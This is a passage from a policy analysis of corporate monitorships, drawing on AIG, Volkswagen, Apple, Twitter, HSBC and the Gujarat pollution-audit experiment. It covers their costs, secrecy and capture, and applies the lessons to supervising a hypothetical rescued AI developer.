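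The gap also shows that if a rescue agreement binds only the company that signs it, that company could escape supervision, deliberately or not, by moving risky work to a subsidiary. The plea agreement guarded against one version of this by letting the DOJ require any buyer of a major Volkswagen business to take on the same obligations.

### AIG's monitor and the trades outside his mandate

The insurer AIG is an example of how much an outsider with a narrow mandate can miss. One imposed by the government had been inside the company for more than three years when the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue it with a loan of up to $85 billion on September 16, 2008.

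In November 2004 AIG paid $126 million to settle charges that it had helped other companies make their accounts look better, notably by moving a bank's troubled assets off the bank's books. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, and the DOJ brought the case. AIG agreed to hire an independent consultant acceptable to both agencies, and the role went to James Cole, a former DOJ official in private practice. Though called a consultant, he was a monitor in the sense used here because he reported to the government. His first task was to review deals AIG had made since 2000 that might have given a customer a misleading accounting result.

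In February 2006, AIG reached a second settlement, for about $1.6 billion, over its own accounts and its part in rigging bids for insurance business. The settlement provided for three more years of outside review, now covering AIG's internal controls over financial reporting, its legal and compliance departments, and the remedial steps it had promised.

AIG's near-collapse began elsewhere, in a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products. The subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that obliged it to cover losses if certain securities failed. At the end of 2007, roughly $78 billion of these contracts covered pools of debt that included many risky home loans. As the pools lost value, customers demanded cash as security, and AIG ran out. Selling the swaps was legal, and no authority had accused AIG of wrongdoing over them, so Cole had not been instructed to ask whether the company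 had sold too many.

That distinction wasn't clear-cut, because a company's controls over financial reporting include how it values what it owes. In February 2008 AIG's accountants found a serious weakness in how it valued the swaps. Joseph St. Denis, an accounting specialist who resigned from the subsidiary in October 2007, later told Congress that its head had deliberately kept him out of the valuation work. Cole arguably had grounds to examine the valuations, but his reports stayed confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far he did. Even a perfect review of the accounts would have come too late to prevent the losses, because AIG had largely stopped selling swaps on risky home loans by early 2006.

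When President Obama nominated Cole as deputy attorney general in 2010, Republican senators questioned his record at AIG. The criticism was unfair if it meant that he should have stopped the swaps, since he had neither the job nor the power to do so. The people who wrote his mandate wrote it to address AIG's previous offense, because a settlement has to stay close to the original complaint.

Volkswagen's agreement did a little better. It required Thompson to report a defeat device in a vehicle "of any kind", not just the diesel cars in the case. A rescue agreement could go further and require the monitor to report any serious danger to the public, even one outside the mandate. The monitor would not have to search for such dangers, which would keep the job manageable.

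### What a certification proves

Thompson certified that Volkswagen's compliance program was "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations" of fraud and environmental laws. Volkswagen's *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*, part of its 2020 annual report, restates this as a program "that will prevent, detect and punish violations", which is a prediction Thompson never made.

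Most of the evidence the company published was about the program. The company had adopted nearly 300 new or revised policies, a single code of conduct for all its brands and a larger whistleblower system. The civil decree also contained some outcome measures, which are based on the cars rather than the program.

| Measure at Volkswagen | Type | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
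| Training on the code of conduct | Program | Staff have heard the rules | Whether they follow them |
| Whistleblower hotline | Program | Staff have a way to report problems | Problems that nobody dares to report |
| Staff survey on integrity | Program | Employees feel able to act honestly | A small group of engineers who cheat |
| Separate certification department | Program | Developers no longer approve their own cars | Software hidden from both departments |
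| Emissions tests on public roads | Outcome | The tested cars are clean in normal use | Models that nobody tests |
| Later violations found by regulators | Outcome | The company has probably kept to the law | Violations that nobody has found yet |

Some program measures are ambiguous even when the numbers are good. If reports to the hotline double, the company may have more misconduct, or its employees may be more confident that someone will listen. A drop in reports is just as hard to interpret.

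Road tests are much harder to dispute. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the original problem by driving Volkswagen diesels with portable measuring equipment, and published the results in 2014. Under the decree, Volkswagen had to test a third of its US model groups with the same kind of equipment in each of three model years, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could choose which groups. Volkswagen had to publish the results in English and German and could not treat them as business secrets.

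However, the independent part of this program was small. The outside testing firm had to measure only two cars a year, one from each of two model groups, for a total of six. The decree also acknowledged that US law set no standard for deciding from a road test whether a car complied. A bad result would therefore have shown the EPA where to investigate, but would not have established a violation by itself.

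In August 2019, during the monitorship, the EPA announced a problem it had found through its own testing. About 98,000 gasoline cars from the group's brands used less fuel in the official test than on the road, because software changed gears differently during the test. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2017, so the discovery provides little evidence about the program Thompson was reviewing. But it shows that regulators can find this kind of problem by testing cars, without assessing the company's culture.

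Volkswagen's later record on its program is mixed. It had planned to introduce its new integrity system in about 850 group companies by 2025, and 639 had started by the end of 2020. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2023* explains that the company ended central management of the effort two years early because progress was faster than expected and scores on the survey question about integrity were consistently high. The answers may well have been sincere, but the company relied on one of the weaker measures in the table to decide that it needed less central control.

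The certification is still useful because Thompson could have withheld it, which would have embarrassed Volkswagen and exposed it to another year of supervision. The company clearly worked to obtain it, and the certification is good evidence that a competent outsider saw the program operating in 2020. But a regulator would have to keep testing the cars after the monitor left to learn whether they were clean.

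### Do monitored companies offend less?

One company's record can't show whether monitors work in general, and the evidence across companies is thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Corporate Crime* (2009) that the DOJ had no measures of how well its deferred and non-prosecution agreements worked. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), law professor Brandon Garrett counted 255 such agreements made between 2001 and 2012, of which 65, about a quarter, required a monitor.

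Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the DOJ before. Some of those companies had been under a monitor. Biomet, a maker of medical implants, accepted a monitor in a 2012 bribery settlement. The DOJ later found that it had kept using a Brazilian distributor known to have paid bribes, and in 2017 the company, by then part of Zimmer Biomet, had to accept a second monitor.

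Counting such cases will not show whether monitors work, because prosecutors tend to impose them on the companies they trust least. Suppose 30 percent of high-risk companies would offend again without a monitor, but only 20 percent do with one. Companies that seem safer get no monitor, and 10 percent of them offend again. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the monitored companies reoffend at twice the rate of the others, even though monitors cut their rate by a third.

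A monitor may also uncover violations that would have stayed hidden at an unmonitored company, which makes monitors look worse. But a simple before-and-after comparison overstates their benefit, because a company usually gets a monitor at the lowest point in its history and would probably improve anyway.

Garrett's count also covers too few companies to show reliably whether monitoring reduces repeat offending. Suppose about 15 percent of companies in both the monitored and unmonitored groups were likely to offend again. With 65 companies in one group and 190 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ten percentage points. If monitors cut repeat offending by a third, from 15 percent to 10, the difference would be only five points, and a study of this size would probably miss that worthwhile benefit.

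Better numbers exist for police departments, which the DOJ has also placed under consent decrees with monitors. *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) studied 23 police agencies and found that civil rights lawsuits against them were 23 to 36 percent less likely once a decree was in place. *Going Local* (Goh, 2020) found that federal interventions with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29 percent fewer deaths caused by police, while those without one had no clear effect.

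These studies use outcomes that police departments can't easily redefine, and the second separates the monitor's effect from that of the rest of the settlement. But the departments under monitors may have differed from the others in other ways. Unlike a company, a police department can't move its work to a subsidiary and has no shareholders who profit from a violation. The results make it plausible that court-backed monitoring changes behavior, but the size of the effect may not carry over to companies.

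Legal scholars disagree about how much monitors can achieve. In *The Corporate Monitor*, Khanna and Dickinson (2007) thought monitors could deter violations and supplement enforcement agencies' limited staff, if settlements defined the monitors' powers carefully. In *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess (2009) were more doubtful. Drawing on interviews with people involved in monitorships, they concluded that many fell short of their promise to reform a company's culture and only improved its policies and procedures. Volkswagen's 300 new policies fit that description, though Thompson's team also tested whether the procedures worked.

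Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor, argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public needs more information about the results of monitorships. This information would also help researchers, especially if the DOJ named the companies for which it had considered a monitor but decided not to require one. Researchers could then compare similar companies before and after a policy change, such as the one in May 2025 that made monitors rarer.

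Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Nonprosecution*, argued that outside supervision is justified when managers personally gain from misconduct, or from failing to look for it, and shareholders can't control them. Otherwise, a fine that hurts shareholders enough will normally lead them to make managers prevent violations, and a monitor adds little. By that standard, a rescued AI developer would be a reasonable candidate for supervision. Its executives could gain a great deal from releasing a model early, and the fines available under an FTC order might be too small for its shareholders to notice.

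## What monitors cost and who pays

Monitors' fees are often confidential, but the known totals range from $200,000 to tens of millions of dollars. The fee may be the smaller part of the cost, because the company also has to pay for the changes the monitor recommends.

### The 2009 survey of monitor fees

The most useful fee figures date from 2009, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress about its survey of companies that had completed a DPA or an NPA with a monitor (Larence 2009, *Corporate Crime*). Thirteen of the 23 companies answered, and eight gave a total cost. These totals ranged from $200,000 to $38.7 million, with a median of $4.8 million. Four were between $2.7 million and $5.7 million, two were about $9 million and $12 million, and the largest was more than the other seven combined. Monthly payments ranged from $8,000 to $2.1 million, and the best-paid people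 on the monitors' teams charged between $290 and $895 an hour.

Nine of the 13 companies considered the total cost reasonable for the work, and three did not. Only three thought the hourly rate was high, while seven complained about how much the monitor did or failed to do. One company said that 20 to 30 lawyers billed it every day, and that the monitor's team attended a community service meeting although the case concerned securities fraud. The monitor declined to give the GAO its own account. A small company said its monitor filed none of the required reports in the first two years, then billed it unexpectedly large amounts while catching up.

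Companies had little power to contest their monitors' fees. The DOJ approves the monitor, but it isn't a party to the contract that sets the fee. Seven of the 13 companies' contracts had no provision for dismissing the monitor, and three forbade it. Before signing its contract, one company told a US attorney that its monitor's proposed fees were unreasonably high. The US attorney declined to intervene, and the company accepted the fees because it didn't want to start on bad terms with its monitor.

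Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, and most of their fees were smaller than the one former attorney general John Ashcroft stood to collect for monitoring Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. His fee was expected to be between $28 million and $52 million, and he had not competed for the job. His appointment helped prompt Congress to look into monitors.

### Apple's dispute with its e-books monitor

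In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. The DOJ and the states that had sued Apple initially proposed that a monitor check its compliance with the whole judgment for ten years. Cote reduced the term to two years and limited the job to reviewing Apple's antitrust policies and training. She had explained that a general check of compliance "could be a very expensive and intrusive undertaking" (*United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al*, Cote, 2014).

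Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the DOJ. He asked for $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee, or $1,265 in all. He also asked for $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer to help him. Apple offered $800 for Bromwich and $700 for the lawyer. Bromwich billed $138,432.40 in his first two weeks, and Apple accused him of starting early to earn more. Apple's own outside firm charged more than $1,000 an hour, according to Fortune's *Never get between an Apple antitrust monitor and his per diem* (2013). After mediation, Bromwich's rate came down to $1,000.

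*Rocky term of Apple's ebooks antitrust monitor will expire Friday* (Parloff, 2015) reports that the monitor's team billed more than $869,000 in the first six months, the only period for which the invoices are public. iMore's *iBooks anti-trust monitor once again under fire for antics, billings* repeats a later Wall Street Journal figure of more than $2.65 million. Apple's revenue was about $171 billion a year at the time, or roughly $2.65 million every eight minutes.

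In *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit was more troubled by how the monitor's fee worked than by hardship, which it did not think was Apple's complaint. Bromwich negotiated the fee with the governments that had nominated him, and Apple paid it. Because he charged by the hour, Apple could suspect him of asking for extra interviews to earn more. But if Apple complained, it threatened the income of someone who worked for the court. The judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They let Bromwich stay because Apple would have had to pay any replacement too.

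Apple's own conduct probably increased the bill. Jesse Furman, one of the appeals judges, pointed out that the company waited nearly two months before taking the rate dispute to Cote, who promptly sent it to mediation. At the end of the two years, the DOJ and the states wrote in a joint letter with Apple, *United States v. Apple Inc., et al* (Sutton, McCuaig, Lipman and colleagues, 2015), that Apple's lack of cooperation had forced Bromwich to spend "considerably more time and resources" than necessary. Apple replied in the same letter that it had asserted its rights in good faith. By then Bromwich had conducted more than 100 interviews and made more than 100 recommendations, and Apple had adopted almost all of them.

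Bromwich also cost relatively little because he could not investigate whether Apple's staff were actually obeying antitrust law, a limit the appeals court confirmed in February 2014. A monitor who has to test an AI developer's conduct as well as its policies will need a larger team.

### Why the total keeps growing

A monitor who charges by the hour earns more by taking longer, and a vague mandate makes it easy to find more to do. Each recommendation creates work for the company, which has to carry it out, and for the monitor, who has to check the result.

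The company's share of that work can be much larger. About 10,000 Apple employees took an online antitrust course during the monitorship. If such a course lasts an hour and an hour of staff time costs $100, the company spends $1 million each time it runs the course. A monitor who spends 20 hours reviewing the course at $1,000 an hour charges $20,000.

Boeing's promised investment of $455 million and the $8 billion that Meta says it has spent on privacy are far larger than any fee in the GAO's survey, though both companies would have spent some of the money anyway.

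### The DOJ's May 2025 policy

The DOJ's Criminal Division tried to control these costs in May 2025. Under Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, prosecutors must weigh four things before requiring a monitor:

- the risk that the company will commit another crime that significantly affects US interests
- whether another regulator can supervise the company well enough
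- how effective its compliance program and culture already are
- whether it can test and update that program itself

If prosecutors want a monitor, the agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, and the budget includes team size and expected hours. The monitor also submits a new estimate before each phase. The Criminal Division must approve that estimate before the phase begins, and the monitor can't collect more without the division's written permission. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year.

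The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the cost limits and the meetings among the most notable changes. But monitors were already rare. The DOJ's Fraud Section, part of the Criminal Division, imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*.

The policy addresses complaints that companies had made for years. In Larence's earlier testimony of June 2009, also titled *Corporate Crime*, two companies said they would have liked a cost estimate at the start, and another suggested regular meetings with the DOJ. The policy provides both. It also gives prosecutors control of the bill, and a monitor can't easily ignore them. A company billed daily by 30 lawyers could now complain to the prosecutors, who would have seen the size of the team in advance.

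However, a monitor can't budget for a problem that nobody has found yet. Suppose a monitor at an AI developer discovers in October that the logs of three safety tests are missing, and that reconstructing them would take 2,000 hours. At $600 an hour, that is $1.2 million outside the budget. The monitor would have to convince the DOJ that the work was necessary before getting paid, and an administration that had lost interest in the case could refuse. The company also receives the budget, so it can see roughly how thoroughly the monitor plans to investigate. And a low cap on rates could deter the engineers the monitor most needs, because AI developers can pay them more.

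The policy would also fit a rescued developer badly because the developer may have committed no crime and made no profit. The policy requires the monitor's costs to be proportionate to the severity of the crime and to the company's profits, size, and risk.

The policy applies only to the Criminal Division, so a rescue contract or an FTC order could keep the approved budget but let the monitor spend a reserve of perhaps 20 percent without asking anyone. The company could also be shown only the total, so that the budget doesn't reveal where the monitor will look.

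### An estimate for an AI developer

The DOJ's cost rules suit short assignments. A companion memo, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025), limits corporate settlement terms to three years "except in exceedingly rare cases". Even a modest monitoring team becomes expensive over twenty years.

Suppose the monitor of an AI developer needs 30 specialists, who each work 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour:

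30 × 1,800 × $600 = $32.4 million a year

That comes to $648 million over twenty years, or about $404 million in present value at a 5 percent annual discount rate. The monthly cost of $2.7 million is higher than any in the GAO's survey, though prices have risen a lot since 2009. Thirty people is not extravagant, since a single law firm supplied Volkswagen's monitor with more than 20.

Computing for tests would cost extra. If testing one model takes 1,000 AI chips for 30 days at $3 per chip per hour, it costs $2.16 million. Testing four models a year would bring the annual total to about $41 million. The computing cost is the least certain part of the estimate, because a test might need a tenth as much computing or ten times as much.

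The monitor's fees of $32.4 million a year are about 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $68 billion. Such a company would probably care much more about delay. If a new model would add 5 percent to its revenue, each day of waiting for the monitor's approval costs it about $9.3 million in sales, so four days cost more than a year of fees. A drafter who wants the company to cooperate should therefore worry less about the monitor's rates than about how quickly the monitor has to finish each test.

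A company that has just left a rescue might be far smaller. With revenue of $500 million, it would owe 6.5 percent of revenue in fees, or 8.2 percent including computing. If its profit margin were 5 percent, the fees alone would exceed its profit. Cutting the team to fit the company's revenue would be risky, because a stolen model is just as dangerous when it comes from a company with little revenue.

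The result depends most on three assumptions: the rate, the size of the team, and whether the team stays that large for twenty years.

| Assumption, before computing | Cost per year | Cost over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 specialists at $600 an hour | $32.4 million | $648 million |
| 30 specialists at $1,000 an hour, Bromwich's final rate | $54 million | $1.08 billion |
| 10 specialists at $600 an hour | $10.8 million | $216 million |
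| 30 specialists for five years, then 10 | $32.4 million, then $10.8 million | $324 million |
| 30 salaried specialists at $400,000 each, including overhead | $12 million | $240 million |

The salaried team is the most interesting alternative. A specialist billed at $600 an hour costs $1.08 million a year, and much of that may go to the specialist's firm. Few people would set up a new organization for a three-year monitorship, but a twenty-year term justifies hiring permanent staff. The $400,000 figure may be too low for the best AI engineers, but even at $800,000 each, the team would cost less than one that bills by the hour.

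### Three possible payers

The company usually pays the monitor directly. This costs taxpayers nothing, and a company that obstructs the monitor pays for the extra hours. But the company can also withhold payment to put pressure on the monitor. Bromwich complained in court that Apple had declined to pay because it disliked what he had put in a report. There is also evidence that auditors go easier on the firms that pay them. And if a rescued developer fails again, its monitor may have to stop work and wait with the other creditors to be paid, just when someone might be trying to buy or steal the models.

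The government could pay instead, which would remove the company's hold over the monitor but make the monitor dependent on annual budgets. Congress could cut the funding without openly repealing the safety conditions, and an administration that wanted the developer to grow faster might encourage Congress to do so. The government also uses private monitors partly because it lacks the staff to do the job. Larence testified in June that prosecutors in four offices cited limited time and resources as a reason for requiring a monitor, and prosecutors in five cited limited expertise.

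A fund that the company pays into but does not control would avoid most of these problems. The rescue agreement would fix the company's payments and an independent trustee would pay the monitor, so the company couldn't withhold money over an unwelcome report or save any by getting a lighter inspection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already works somewhat like this, funding itself mainly through fees it charges the national banks it supervises. A private trustee would be simpler than a federal agency, because agencies generally have to hand the money they receive to the Treasury and would need permission from Congress to keep it in a fund.

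A fund still needs someone to refuse wasteful bills. The trustee could approve the yearly budget, and a retired judge could settle disputes over it, much as mediation settled Bromwich's rate. Neither should have a stake in the company or in the loan's repayment.

The best time to fill the fund is during the rescue. Five years of fees at $32.4 million a year would total $162 million, or 1.6 percent of a $10 billion rescue. After that, the company could pay 1 percent of its revenue each year, up to the monitor's full cost. The large developer would cover the full cost, but the one with $500 million in revenue would pay only $5 million, and the government would have to provide the rest or accept a smaller team.

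## Preventing monitor capture

Paying the monitor from a fund removes one reason to please the company, but others remain. Monitor capture occurs when a monitor's findings reflect the interests of the company, or of another party, instead of the facts. This can happen without bribery or lying, as when a monitor accepts an explanation it should have checked further or describes a breach as an area for improvement.

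### How monitors lose their independence

Payment is the most obvious way for a company to capture its monitor. A company that pays its monitor can dispute a strict monitor's bills and hire the cheapest candidate, who may charge less because they skip tests. An observer can compare the fee with the cost of doing the work properly, and if the fee is too low, the monitor is probably leaving out some of the work.

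The hope of future work from a company can influence its monitor even when someone else pays the monitor's current fee. A law firm that earns $10 million from a monitorship might hope for $50 million of ordinary legal work from the same company afterward. A new contract between the monitor's firm and the company or one of its main investors within a few years of the term is a warning sign.

Monitors also depend on the company for information. PwC, for example, tested the privacy controls that Facebook's managers had described. It helps to check who found the problems listed in a monitor's reports, because if the company had already reported nearly all of them, the reports don't show that the monitor could find something the company wanted to hide.

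Familiarity takes longer to affect a monitor's judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A monitor who has worked beside the same engineers for eight years may come to see problems as they do. It is a worrying sign if the monitor finds fewer problems each year while regulators, journalists or whistleblowers find as many as before.

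Secrecy makes monitor capture harder to detect because outsiders can't compare the monitor's findings with the facts. They can still notice when a company quotes a monitor's praise but won't release the rest of the report.

These signs are reasons to check the monitor's work, but they don't prove capture. A monitor may find fewer problems because the company has improved, and a firm may win later work because it is good at the job. Researchers in India did this kind of checking on a large scale.

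### The Gujarat pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

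Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and her colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

Working with the regulator, the researchers chose 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

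1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants without warning and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
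4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The researchers could then measure how often auditors reported falsely under each system.

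Under the old rules, auditors routinely filed false reports. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
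| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

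About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that several of the authors belong to, reports a 28 percent reduction. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

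Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports exposed mainly the dirtiest plants to severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where it exceeded a limit by less than half.

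The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They introduced most of the new rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, and auditors reported sharply higher pollution just as it began, which suggests it helped. The researchers also argued that the rules depend on one another. Without repeated readings, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant.

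Gujarat's later experience shows that regulators are most likely to drop the repeated readings. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the evaluation's funder, the regulator's leadership approved the random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeated readings in 2012. The first two took effect in 2015, when software began assigning auditors. As of 2019, officials were still checking the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. India's national rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

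### From 473 plants to one company

A rescued AI developer would be one company with one monitor, so several things that worked in Gujarat would work differently.

A Gujarat auditor who lost certification lost all of this business at once, so auditors had a strong reason to be accurate. A monitor with a single client and a long term also has a lot to lose, but only if someone is willing to dismiss them. The Gujarat plants were also small, with investments of less than about $2 million each. A large developer can hire former officials, lobby the agency that supervises the monitor, and challenge unwelcome findings in court.

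The experiment also compared one set of measurements with another. Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar results, whereas experts can disagree in good faith about whether a safety program is "reasonably designed". Repeating a monitor's work is therefore useful mainly for terms with a measurable result, such as whether a dummy file left the company's servers.

For terms like that, a single company may be enough, because one monitor can run hundreds of tests a year. Suppose an independent laboratory repeats a random 20 percent of them, and that a repeated test always exposes a false result. The chance of catching at least one of *n* false results is then:

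1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance of detection is 20 percent for one false result, 67 percent for five and 89 percent for ten. A monitor who routinely hides failures would almost certainly get caught, but one who hides a single important failure probably would not. The laboratory should therefore always repeat the most important tests, such as the last one before a release, and choose the other tests to repeat at random.

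A run of scores just under the limit could also be a warning sign. If a developer may not release a model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its last six models scored between 46 and 49, the monitor may be reporting scores lower than the true ones. But the developer may also have trained its models to score just below 50, so the pattern alone wouldn't show who was responsible.

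Accurate reports did little to change plants that faced only mild sanctions. An honest monitor would probably achieve just as little at a developer that faced a penalty of only $53,088 a day for ignoring its FTC order.

### Twitter, EY and pressure from the government

The company isn't the only party with an interest in what a monitor finds. At Twitter, an assessor complained of pressure from the FTC.

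Twitter accepted its first FTC order in 2011, after hackers broke into its internal systems. The order barred the company from misleading users about security and required regular outside assessments. In 2019 Twitter admitted that it had targeted advertising at people using phone numbers and email addresses they had supplied to protect their accounts. Senator Markey's office recounts this history in a letter to the FTC. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in May 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and accepted a stricter order.

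That July, Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had fired as head of security in January, filed a whistleblower complaint with the FTC, the DOJ and the SEC. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and had misled regulators about its security. Twitter called the account inaccurate. In September, Zatko told the Senate that the FTC was letting companies evaluate themselves. The public learned of the misused phone numbers from Twitter and of the alleged security failures from Zatko, not from the outside assessments.

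Twitter's 2022 order with the FTC was meant to produce better assessments. Like Facebook's 2020 order, it barred the assessor from relying primarily on what managers said. Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) as its assessor in July 2022. Elon Musk bought the company on October 27, renamed it X, and cut its staff in at least five rounds. The FTC responded with 17 letters containing more than 200 demands and sought to question Musk under oath. EY resigned without completing the assessment.

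In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end or change the order, arguing that the FTC's investigation had "spiraled out of control". Both sides relied on the sworn testimony of David Roque, a partner at EY. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out that testimony in detail in *United States v. Twitter, Inc* (2023).

X quoted Roque's complaints about the FTC. He testified that FTC staff had suggested what the results should be before EY had begun any testing, and that he understood them to expect deficiencies in Twitter's program. At a meeting in January 2023, the staff also gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out. Roque found this unusual and said he felt "as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome".

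The government quoted Roque's reasons for resigning, which mostly concerned X. EY had planned to start work at X in January 2023, but in December X said it didn't have the staff to help. EY asked again at least once a week. In February X offered a start date of March 15, which EY feared was too late to test everything the order required. So many people had left X that nobody was in charge of some of its controls. EY also doubted that X still had an executive who could vouch for the information it would provide.

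Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected X's request on November 16, 2023. He explained that X's privacy duties came from the FTC's order, and that he could change only the court's own order, which had imposed the penalty and required Twitter to accept the FTC's new terms. X would still be bound by the FTC's order even if he canceled the court's. For the same reason, he saw no basis for stopping the FTC from questioning Musk. He did not decide whether FTC staff had put improper pressure on EY.

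The FTC's list of procedures seems defensible. EY thought its job was to look at processes and controls, not the details FTC staff asked about, and the same approach had weakened PwC's assessments of Facebook. It was also reasonable to expect problems at Twitter, which had just lost much of its security staff. According to a submission by Check My Ads, an online advertising watchdog, the FTC told Congress in 2024 that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order, and that longtime security staff had stepped in to reduce the risks.

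But the FTC staff made a mistake if they told EY what to conclude. If EY had then reported serious deficiencies, X could have dismissed the findings as the FTC's opinion. A rescue agreement could let the government tell the monitor what to test but not what to find, and could require the government to put every instruction in writing and send the company a copy.

That rule would do less to stop officials from pressing for a lenient report, because the company would have no reason to complain. This risk has grown since June 2026, when a Supreme Court ruling gave the president more control over the FTC's members.

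The ruling could reshape the FTC and other independent agencies, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. A president who favored a company could use the FTC to discourage the company's assessor from investigating too closely, and outsiders might never find out.

### Secret reports at HSBC and Siemens

If outsiders could read a monitor's reports, they could judge whether the monitor had gone easy on the company. Two court cases show how hard it is to get those reports.

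HSBC accepted a monitor in December 2012 as part of a five-year DPA over money laundering, along with a $1.92 billion fine. In April 2015 the judge overseeing the case, John Gleeson, told the government to file the monitor's first annual report, which it did under seal. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore Jr., a customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, wrote to ask for a copy. Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version in January 2016, over the objections of HSBC and the government.

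The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson in July 2017. The public has a presumptive right to see "judicial documents", meaning those relevant to a court's work. The appeals court held that the report wasn't one, because Gleeson had no authority to supervise how the government carried out the DPA, according to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). Dennis Kelleher, president of the financial reform group Better Markets, objected that HSBC was paying the person who checked it on the government's behalf. He told American Banker (*HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*) that with the report sealed, outsiders could never be sure the monitor was doing the work properly.

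The public knew some of what was in the 1,000-page report because HSBC itself had disclosed that the monitor found serious and continuing problems, as the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants* notes. Those findings are evidence that this monitor was not captured. But HSBC decided how much to reveal, and a company with a captured monitor would have the same choice.

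The ruling matters when choosing between a consent decree and a DPA. A judge supervising a consent decree may need the monitor's report to decide whether the company is in contempt, so the public would have a much stronger claim to see the report than under a DPA.

Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in a foreign bribery case in 2008 and agreed to pay $1.6 billion. Its monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel, made more than 150 recommendations over four years and certified each year that Siemens was complying with the plea agreement. In 2013 the nonprofit news organization 100Reporters tried a different route, requesting his reports from the DOJ under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. It sued for the reports in 2014.

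The DOJ argued that releasing the reports would hurt its ability to fight corporate crime, according to Law360. Siemens said the reports contained confidential business information. Waigel also joined the case. Courthouse News reported that he had promised Siemens confidentiality and feared future monitors would lose access if he broke that promise.

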